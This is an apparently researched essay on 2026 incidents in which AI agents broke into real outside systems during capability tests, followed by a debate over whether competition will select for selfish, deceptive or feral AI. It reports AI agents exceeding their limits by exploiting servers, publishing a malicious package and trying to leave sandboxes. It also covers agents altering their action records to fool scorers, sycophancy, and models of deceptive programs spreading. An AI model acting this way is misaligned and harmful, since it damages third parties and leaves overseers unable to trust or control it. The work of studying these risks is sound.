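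Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve them. The share may also be high because agents with solvable tasks had less need to ask for help.

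Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

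OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were instructed to attack a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours.

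| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried eight times to quit a task it had accidentally made impossible, then entered an outsider's machine | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
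| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's database | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as simulated. It revised this view in a longer assessment published in September. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions.

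The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when there were stronger signs that it was real. It went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. It gave up its original route to publishing only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

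Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. It suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. But it found no single cause in training, and biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning.

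Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### Why software has almost no reality gap

A software sandbox can contain the software itself, whereas a drone simulator uses equations that approximate the behaviour of air. If an engineer installs the same version of a database program in a sandbox and on a company's server, both copies carry out the same instructions and have the same flaws, so a command that exploits a flaw in one will usually work on the other. Practice in a sandbox is therefore more like Thompson's tests on a real chip than like the simulated flights that trained the racing drone.

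A company's server may still differ from a practice environment. It may run another version of the program, have different settings, or have people watching it. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, but it managed to do so only after about 1,400. It spent most of that time trying to open the account it needed, including a long search for a usable email address and a phone number. Account checks exist partly to keep automated programs out, and a practice environment can easily lack them.

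The close resemblance also makes it harder for a model to tell practice from reality. A robot's simulated camera images may look artificial, but a command line looks much the same in a sandbox as on a live server. This only partly excuses Mythos 5, since fresh copies of it could usually tell the difference.

Training may not be isolated from the outside world either. In May, OpenAI agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal server, and by 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that the research model behind most of the July attack was trained while this unintended access existed. Training may therefore have rewarded some of the model's actions because they worked on real systems, which would make the selection partly external.

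The four Claude incidents are clearer evidence that skills carry over from closed environments. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe. The search doesn't rule out milder contact with real systems during training.

### Other explanations for the break-ins

Reinforcement learning may explain less of the agents' skill than it seems to, because language models are also trained on security manuals, source code and descriptions of past attacks during pretraining. On 19 July, for instance, OpenAI's agents adapted a published attack on a known flaw in an operating system. But they also discovered unreported flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure and at Hugging Face, so they weren't only repeating what was in their pretraining text. They may still have learned from that text where to look. To separate the two influences,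 researchers could test the same model before and after reinforcement learning. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

Even if most of the skill came from human text, the case would still be relevant to internal selection, because that text contains what people learned by trial and error.

The companies had also loosened their safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The looser safeguards help to explain why the agents acted as they did, but not how they were able to, because removing a safeguard doesn't teach a model to find a flaw in a server.

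In Anthropic's four incidents, the Claude models reached the internet because the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's agents had no open connection and obtained one by exploiting flaws.

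Faulty tests probably mattered more because they gave models impossible tasks and no good way to stop. When Anthropic replayed its research model's run with an approved way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding that its target was down.

The models received feedback from real systems throughout the incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what worked and what didn't. Early on, one agent volunteered for a risky experiment and its run ended, after which the others warned one another not to repeat the experiment. About 30 hours passed between one agent finding working Hugging Face credentials and another running commands on the platform's servers. The incidents therefore show that a model can learn quickly in an unfamiliar system, much as people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering could learn rocketry by experiment. They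 don't show that a model can succeed in such a system at the first attempt.

We also can't tell from these incidents how often an attempt on an outside system succeeds. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, but most of those runs may never have involved such an attempt.

### Skill and willingness

The ability to break into a system and the willingness to do it can change separately. Anthropic built a simulated test in which a model could find the answer only by going outside the limits of its task. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, Mythos 5.1 was much less willing than Mythos 5, despite being more capable.

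Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, with break-ins so easy that skill hardly mattered. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that training can select for the willingness to attack, at least in a simulation.

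The evidence from OpenAI's training is less direct. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common and that training had reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased, which OpenAI attributes to training that taught agents to work together.

The software developer Simon Willison suspects that reinforcement learning on cybersecurity tasks is central to what went wrong, and says that developers add safety behaviour much later. This may be true of the research model, but some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and that model was already a public product.

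Like the reward-seeking models in earlier experiments, the agents focused on the scorer. At least 20% considered altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The agents didn't behave much like selfish organisms, though. Some risked or gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. One, which had a very large budget left but thought its score was probably already lost, concluded "Sacrifice rational." METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing. Possible explanations are that OpenAI trained the agents to collaborate and that most of them were copies of one model.

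More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, often after recognising that it was outside their task. A few refused on ethical grounds. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records and warns that the resulting summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

### Why physical action is different

Success against real software is weak evidence that a model could succeed at a physical task. Engineers can test a model on an exact copy of a program, but any computer simulation of a lung or a chemical plant is approximate. Physical trials are also much slower than commands on a server, and restoring a backup can't undo physical damage. A break-in could give an AI control of machinery or money to order laboratory work, but the physical part of its plan would still have to work.

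The motives may not carry over either. In these tests the scorer was a program, so the skills that could solve the task could also be used against the scorer. A robot whose work a person inspects has fewer opportunities to do this. Anthropic did find that Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in about 60% of runs on ordinary software and data tasks, so the tendency is not confined to cybersecurity, but those tasks also took place on computers. A robot trained mainly in simulation would be especially dangerous if it kept the habit of treating its surroundings as simulated, but we can't learn from tests on software whether that would happen.

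## The claim that competition will select for selfish AI, and the comparison with domestication

After the 2026 incidents, each company could still retrain its model, restrict it or stop running it. Once many companies and governments use AI to compete, nobody has that power over AI as a whole. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will then shape AI more than its developers do, and that the most influential systems will end up selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one, because people decide which systems get copied.

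### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's first premise is that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary, because an army and an advertising agency want different things from them. Later systems will resemble earlier ones even if nobody copies them directly, because developers reuse designs and training data and imitate successful rivals. Web browsers evolved this way. Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft built the successor to Internet Explorer on the same underlying technology.

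Competition then weakens the other influences on AI. Companies hand work to AI because it is cheap, and at first they check the results. After months without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money. A company that once gave an AI a detailed brief for one advertisement now makes a vague request for a whole campaign, and gives the AI access to bank accounts and authority over other AIs so that it can run the campaign. Companies that refuse lose business to those that don't, and Hendrycks expects countries to face the same pressure. He thinks safety has been eroding for decades. In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could read, whereas the deep learning systems that replaced such programs are more capable but much harder to inspect.

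Finally, Hendrycks argues that selection tends to produce selfish traits. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic if it helps others spread theirs. Neither requires intention. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. The lions aren't trying to spread their genes, but a gene that made males spare all cubs wouldn't last long.

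Hendrycks expects the traits that help an AI compete to include seeming more helpful than it is, gaining resources and being hard to switch off. Weak rules should also help, because an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of an agent that never breaks the law, plus some extra ones.

In nature, cooperation can evolve between relatives or between partners who repay each other. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AIs that surpass them at everything, presumably because people would have little to offer in return. He argues that a few careful developers wouldn't change the outcome, because others would build less altruistic systems that outcompete theirs.

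Hendrycks defines selfishness too broadly to support this conclusion. He says that an AI which takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, the word processor also behaved selfishly when it replaced typists. If anything that spreads and leaves someone worse off is selfish, successful AI will nearly always be selfish, but that isn't very alarming. Narrower traits, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, are alarming, and whether competition favours them depends on what it rewards.

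### More and less Darwinian processes

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first is Lewontin's, which is broad enough to include dog breeding. The second is blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, and this is the source of the tendency towards selfishness. Hendrycks ignores the difference because it matters little in biological theory, but Boudry and Friederich think it is crucial for predicting which traits AI will have.

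They borrow a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. One scale is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. A third is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether small changes in design usually cause small changes in success. Selection can improve a design gradually on a smooth landscape, but easily gets stuck when most small changes are disastrous.

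Wild animals are near the Darwinian end of all these scales. An empire is a marginal case, because it can grow at its rivals' expense without having offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal cases, because they copy themselves but don't vary.

AI development differs from the evolution of wild animals in three ways that Boudry and Friederich consider important. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a system inherits from many others besides its direct predecessor. Engineers make large changes and sometimes start from scratch. Above all, people direct the process with some foresight, both when proposing changes and when choosing which to keep.

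| | Wild animals | Dogs | Commercial AI models | AI that copies itself unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and mating | Mutation and mating | Engineers, training and other AI systems | Whatever changes the copies make |
| Inheritance | From parents | From parents | From any system that developers can copy or imitate | From the parent copy and any code it can find |
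| What decides which get copied | Survival and mating | Breeders | Developers and customers | Finding computers and avoiding deletion |

### Why people might breed for docility

Boudry and Friederich use the common biological criterion for domestication, which is human control of reproduction. Farmers decide which cows breed. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete. Animals that escape and breed by themselves have gone feral.

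People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression. When dogs attacked humans, people often killed them or stopped them from breeding. This selection can be as severe as natural selection, but it works against the traits that worry Hendrycks. AI developers have similar control. They trained GPT-5 themselves rather than letting GPT-4 make slightly different copies of itself that competed for servers. Developers will probably also weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for power, because few customers want them.

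Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated animals aren't always safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI for how well it kills. Their reply shows that the result depends on what the breeders want, which is much less reassuring than showing that AI will be docile.

Competition might also force developers to select for things they don't want. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and accidents are expensive. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

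These examples depend on somebody making carelessness expensive. Suppose a shortcut saves a company $1,000 each time, and regulators catch one use in 50. The company profits on average unless getting caught costs more than $50,000. An airline faces far higher costs for carelessness because a crash is public and kills its own customers. If an AI quietly misleads people who aren't customers, the company may pay nothing.

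Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in other ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, and its engineers can't see how it works. They reply that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics, though with occasional accidents, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. But safety tests may be less reliable for AI than for potatoes, because an AI may be able to tell when it is being tested and change its behavior.

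A model that understands how people select AI might hide its selfish aims to get selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a model would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. This is a sound objection to explaining selfishness by evolution, but reinforcement learning can also give a model unwanted goals, without any struggle for survival. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as non-Darwinian.

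If AI systems started copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to evolve much as Hendrycks fears. They concede that this could be a grave danger to human societies.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that evolvable AI may be close. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines it as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from open surroundings and human control erodes.

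In the Tierra experiment, a small-scale version of an ecosystem scenario, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to the 2026 paper, Boudry says that such experiments have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. None of these programs was remotely intelligent. The rabies virus isn't either, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. The three researchers therefore think evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

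They also think the comparison with farm animals gives false reassurance. Breeding cows for milk or sheep for wool doesn't make them harder to control. People control cows largely because people are cleverer, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that this selection will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, points out that nobody has ever bred an animal to be smarter than humans.

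AI could also evolve much faster than animals. An AI agent can pass on what it has learned by copying its memory or its parameters, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit strong arms. It can also improve its own design deliberately rather than through random mutation. And it can use code written by others, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares to the way bacteria pick up genes from one another. For example, an agent that needs to read an unfamiliar kind of file can install a program for it in seconds.

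Boudry and Friederich count this kind of borrowing as a reason to call AI development less Darwinian, while the 2026 paper counts it as a reason to worry. Both views are reasonable, because borrowing mixes lineages but also lets a useful trick reach many systems in one step. For safety, how fast a dangerous trick can spread matters more than how closely the process resembles biological evolution.

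Attempts at control can also go wrong, because imperfect control favours whatever escapes it. Suppose a million copies of a self-copying program are running, and 100 of them have a quirk that hides them from security software. Each sweep by the software deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. After one sweep, 1% of the surviving copies have the quirk. After two sweeps half of them do, and after three, 99%. Only about 100 copies are left by then, but the next sweep will miss nearly all of them. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way.

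For this reason, the three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material that must be tracked, and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Complete control would be hard to achieve now because companies have already published the parameters of many capable models and can't recall the copies.

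### Boudry's reply

Boudry's response, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, denies that AI development is close to an ecosystem scenario. The 2026 paper uses the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of research moving in that direction. Boudry answers that its agents reproduced according to their scores on coding benchmarks, which people had chosen, so this was still breeding. That is correct, but people can choose a criterion and still fail to select for what they meant by it, as when one of those agents got a perfect score by removing the evidence its selector relied on.

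The paper also says that many different people now shape AI. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and then users, hobbyists and rival companies decide which versions spread. The paper describes this as more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that farming was never centralised either. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, each with their own preferences, often without thinking about it. He argues that varied preferences should produce varied AI, as they produced greyhounds and poodles, and make it less likely that all AI evolves towards one selfish type.

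That holds for preferences on which people differ, but those that most people share, such as a liking for praise, push selection in the same direction however many breeders there are.

Boudry argues that a system doesn't develop a desire for dominance just because it becomes more capable. Developers have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now play far better than any human, but they are no harder to control. The point about desires is fair, but a chess program can only choose moves. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out by exploiting flaws that a less capable model might not have found, so their greater ability made them harder to contain, whether or not they wanted to dominate anybody.

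Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and agrees that it would be hard to eradicate. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that people would have docile AI to hunt the feral kind. The last point is plausible, but it assumes that most capable AI stays docile, which is what the two sides disagree about.

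### What testing can miss

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its visible behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. Over a billion tasks in use, the system would fail this way about a thousand times.

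In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but notes that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. That is true, but a flaw in an AI model could do far more harm than one in a litter of puppies, because a company may run millions of copies of the model, all with the same flaw.

Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which says that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution also causes harm. Fear of nuclear power, for instance, kept coal plants running, and their pollution killed tens of thousands of people. Both sides nevertheless support banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves, though they disagree about how urgent the ban is.

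The deeper disagreement is about deception. Boudry says that deception in nature benefits the deceiver's genes. A moth whose wings look like a predator's eyes leaves more offspring if birds are fooled. He argues that a language model in use gains no such benefit, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, its apparent deception is only an imitation of the people who wrote its training text.

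This argument is weaker because many developers pay attention to how users react, and some train their models on those reactions.

### When users are the selector

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and released the update anyway.

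A small change in the weights can be enough to cause this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer has the higher user rating in both cases, but the main reward outweighs the ratings when they count for less than 40%.

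Domestication gives people what they select for, which may be something that merely pleases them. Buyers liked flat-faced pugs, so breeders produced pugs with faces so flat that many have trouble breathing. OpenAI made the same sort of mistake when it unintentionally built a flatterer. Users pressed a button after answers they liked, without necessarily wanting a model that flattered them.

Boudry compares AI that people have bred for engagement to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. He argues that the harm is real but comes from ordinary human motives such as profit, and that saying the cigarette manipulates the smoker adds nothing. He seems right about where the harm comes from, but this doesn't support the claim that a model's future never depends on whether it misleads people. If insincere praise earns better ratings and the developer trains on those ratings, insincere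 praise becomes more common because it worked on the people giving the ratings.

Pleasing users can also protect a model from being switched off. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. This required no drive for self-preservation in GPT-4o, because users' attachment to it had much the same effect. Hendrycks predicted something close to this when he listed traits that make an AI inconvenient to deactivate.

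Still, people remained in control throughout. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, added sycophancy to its pre-release tests, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The case is good evidence that breeders can correct a mistake once they notice it. They noticed this one quickly because the flattery was absurd, and a milder version that users liked just as much might have survived.

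### Would AI without drives be harmless?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect AI to serve people rather than compete with them. An organism dies unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself, and natural selection has given it drives that help it survive. A language model has no body to maintain. It produces text for people and its goals come from their prompts, so Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to preserve itself, seek dominance or compete for resources.

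He also argues that language models absorb human values from their training text, and that the real difficulty is getting them to apply those values intelligently.

Heylighen is probably right that nothing in a language model corresponds to hunger, but a system can take all its goals from people and still do harm if it goes too far in pursuing them. GPT-4o flattered people without needing a goal of its own, and flattery is extremely submissive behavior. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into someone else's servers to carry out a task they had been given. The human text from which a model learns kindness also contains a great deal of lying, as Boudry himself notes when explaining why models sometimes appear deceptive.

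Heylighen's argument is also only about how language models came about, and doesn't cover what selection might add later. If people keep the systems that persist longest at a task, or that users are most reluctant to lose, they will favour some of the effects of a survival drive, even if they never create anything like hunger.

### Ellen's claim about selection in the world

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI risk, thinks most of this debate underestimates evolution. AI researchers often dismiss it as a slow, stupid algorithm that gradient descent has replaced. Ellen replies that they are thinking of a program that runs inside a computer, which a programmer can swap for a better one, but that evolution in the world isn't optional. Any code whose effects help it continue to exist will tend to become more common, whatever its designers intended.

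Ellen argues that internal selection, which here includes everything an AI learns, can't replace this external selection. Each time an AI learns something, it produces new code, and the world then selects among the results. An intelligent system produces intelligent variations, so external selection doesn't have to be slow or stupid.

Ellen mainly has in mind a fully autonomous AI that maintains and reproduces its own hardware, including its mines, factories and power stations. "Code" here includes the physical arrangement of chips and machines. Even a single AI that controlled everything would evolve, because some of its many components would last longer or spread further than others. Ellen expects this artificial population to eventually develop needs that are incompatible with human life.

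The first part of this is hard to deny, since whatever lasts and spreads is what we will find later. But selection can be present without being strong enough to decide the outcome. Suppose that in each round a trait makes a component 1% more likely to be copied, while a checking system finds and removes a tenth of the components that have it. The ratio of carriers to other components then falls by about 9% each round, and the trait dies out. To show that external selection must win, Ellen has to show that no checking system can keep up with harmful traits as they appear. That may be true over very long periods, since a checking system can fail too, but it doesn't follow from the fact that evolution applies to everything.

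A commenter on *Deconfusing AI and evolution* questions whether a fully autonomous AI would have to modify its own core, and asks how drifting values differ from fixed principles applied to new circumstances. If an AI could keep its central aims in a part that it copies exactly and never edits, those aims would vary much less, leaving less for selection to act on.

The argument is also still far from applying to the AI of 2026. People still own the chip factories and the power stations, and their decisions are the largest influence on which AI is selected.

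### From breeding to an ecosystem

Boudry and Friederich's concession and the 2026 paper suggest much the same test for when breeding has ended, which is whether AI systems reproduce without anybody's permission. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn it into five properties that regulators could check for:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances of itself.
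- Its prompts, memories, tools or parameters persist from one version to the next.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its own code or merging with another model.
- Something makes some versions spread more than others, such as rewards, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- It can act on its surroundings, for instance through a browser, a cloud computing account or a robot.

Companies already build agents with memories, self-written tools and internet access, and they constantly compare versions. Rana and Singh cite one agent that refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. This still fits the breeder scenario, mostly because people start the copies and pay for the computers. Even that distinction has begun to weaken. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they made unauthorised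 copies by exploiting flaws in the computers they ran on. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but it would make an ecosystem scenario possible.

A feral population of AIs lasts only if each copy starts, on average, more than one other before somebody deletes it or it runs out of money for computing. In ten generations, a thousand copies would shrink to about 350 at an average of 0.9, but grow to about 2,600 at an average of 1.1. A modest improvement in stealing computing power or avoiding detection could therefore decide whether the population dies out or spreads. For the population to evolve, the copies must also vary in ways that later copies inherit. Without that variation, they could still be a serious nuisance, like a computer virus, but they wouldn't evolve into something worse.

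People could also lose control without any AI escaping. A company might let its AI systems design, test and choose their successors, while people approve results they no longer have time to examine. Boudry and Friederich say this wouldn't be blind selection, because an intelligent AI would be doing the choosing. They suggest that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to leave its own development to chance. But if the AI is the breeder, the traits of later systems depend on what that AI selects for, so its motives matter as much as the breeders' did with dogs.

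Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each agent's ancestry, including its memories, tools and training rewards. They would also forbid agents from buying computing power or deploying themselves unsupervised, and would require a way to revoke every variant. Companies that run models on their own servers could follow these rules, but the rules would be much harder to enforce on someone who has downloaded a published model and wants to run it unsupervised.

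## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Hendrycks and his critics argue almost entirely in words rather than with formal models. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, hadn't built a formal model, since biologists and economists routinely build them for such processes.

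Cowen wanted a model to include the fact that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to include people's ability to offer AIs something like an employment contract. Economists treat such contracts as a principal-agent problem, because the employer can't see everything the worker does. In the standard theory, the right contract gets the best possible result from a worker who doesn't mind risk, but a worker who dislikes risk shirks somewhat. Cowen added that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

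Mathematical models of selection among AI systems appeared in 2026. They mostly leave out contracts, but in two of them people favour the AIs they approve of, and the outcome depends on how well people can judge AIs.

### A tree of programs that design their successors

Harris models AIs that design their own successors, while people decide only how much computing each one gets. Let Qₙₘ be the probability that program m, when it designs a successor, designs program n. The full grid of these probabilities is the transition matrix. Let fₘ be program m's fitness, meaning the computing that people give to its descendants. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

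yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

In Harris's model, each design leads to new ones and no lineage returns to an old one, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. Biological mutations, by contrast, are small and roughly reversible.

Fisher's theorem guarantees that average fitness rises only if copying is faithful, which it almost never is among AI systems. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two programs, A and B. A has fitness 2 and B has fitness 1, but all of A's descendants have fitness 1 and all of B's have fitness 1.5. After one generation, there are two descendants of A for every descendant of B, and average fitness has dropped from 1.5 to 1.17. Although A started with twice B's fitness, B's descendants make up 95% of the population after ten generations.

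Harris describes this with the lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor of everything descended from a program. If one unit of program n leaves Zₙ(s) units of descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is the limit of

Zₙ(s)^(1/s)

as s grows. It is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. When two lineages have exponents that settle down in this way, the one with the higher exponent takes over. A developer who ranks programs by their current scores may therefore pick the wrong ancestor.

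Even biological evolution needn't favour the fittest type. Suppose fitness depends on two traits and peaks at 2 for one combination of them, but a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide. Most offspring then fall outside the peak, and Harris's formula gives a long-run growth factor of about 0.76. A peak half as high but ten times as wide as a typical mutation gives about 0.90, so the type on the lower peak prevails. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

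In AI evolution, fitness can even fall to zero if every program has only one possible successor and each successor is less fit than its parent. Selection can't prevent this decline because there are no alternatives to select from.

### Locked copies

Harris's remedy is a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value and nearly all programs end up with fitness close to it.

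If a program reaches a fitness of 1.8, its locked copies multiply by 1.8 in every later generation. Other lines can keep up only if they keep producing programs about as fit, and those programs leave locked copies too.

The guarantee is much weaker if the only requirement is that a share η of each program's successors be at least as fit as their parent. If η is 0.1, the long-run geometric average of fitness could be as low as a tenth of the maximum.

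One drawback of locking is that nearly the whole population eventually consists of locked copies, which design nothing new. Locking also preserves whatever people reward, including things they reward by mistake.

High fitness doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Harris proves that expected usefulness converges to its value for the fittest programs if average usefulness at each fitness level is bounded and changes continuously with fitness. This convergence is not guaranteed if failures can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a working program has a usefulness of 1, but one program in a million fails and has a usefulness of −10 million. The average usefulness is then about −9. If possible losses have no limit, expected usefulness can be infinitely negative even as the share of failing programs shrinks towards zero.

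If fitness has no upper limit, a new program may be so fit that its descendants outnumber all earlier programs, and many of those descendants may be useless. Locking can't prevent this from happening repeatedly.

### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values, because total fitness is highest only when both parts are.

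For example, suppose a deceptive program has capability 1.0 and gains another 0.5 from deception, for a fitness of 1.5. An honest rival has capability 1.4 and therefore a fitness of 1.4. Both make exact copies of themselves. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.5/1.4, or about 1.07, in each generation. If the two start in equal numbers, deceptive programs make up 67% of the population after 10 generations and 80% after 20. By then average capability has fallen from 1.2 to 1.08, but someone who tracked only average fitness would see an improvement, from 1.45 to 1.48.

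The loss of capability is temporary if a program can be both highly capable and deceptive. Suppose one in a thousand of the initial programs has a capability of 1.4 and also gains 0.5 from deception. Their descendants make up about 15% of the population after 20 generations and 96% after 40, by which time the population has recovered its capability and is nearly all deceptive.

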